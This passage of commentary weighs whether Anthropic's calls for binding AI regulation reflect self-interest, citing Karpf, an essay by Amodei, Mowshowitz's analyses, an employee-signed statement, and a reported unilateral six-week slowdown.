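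Karpf wrote this in September, and Amodei's November essay partly answers the objection. In it, he calls for laws instead of voluntary promises, including a government power to block the release or even the training of a dangerous model, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company trying only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for that, but rules that apply to everyone may still favour a company that already follows most of them, and a proposal requires nothing of the company until it becomes law. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, which seems about right.

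If interests explain how such a company behaves, its leaders should support limits that bind their competitors too, and do little alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, now signed by 1,386 employees, describes the same pressure, saying that no company or country wants to be the only one to slow down. After reading the prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would take in evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic has since slowed down alone, for six weeks so far.
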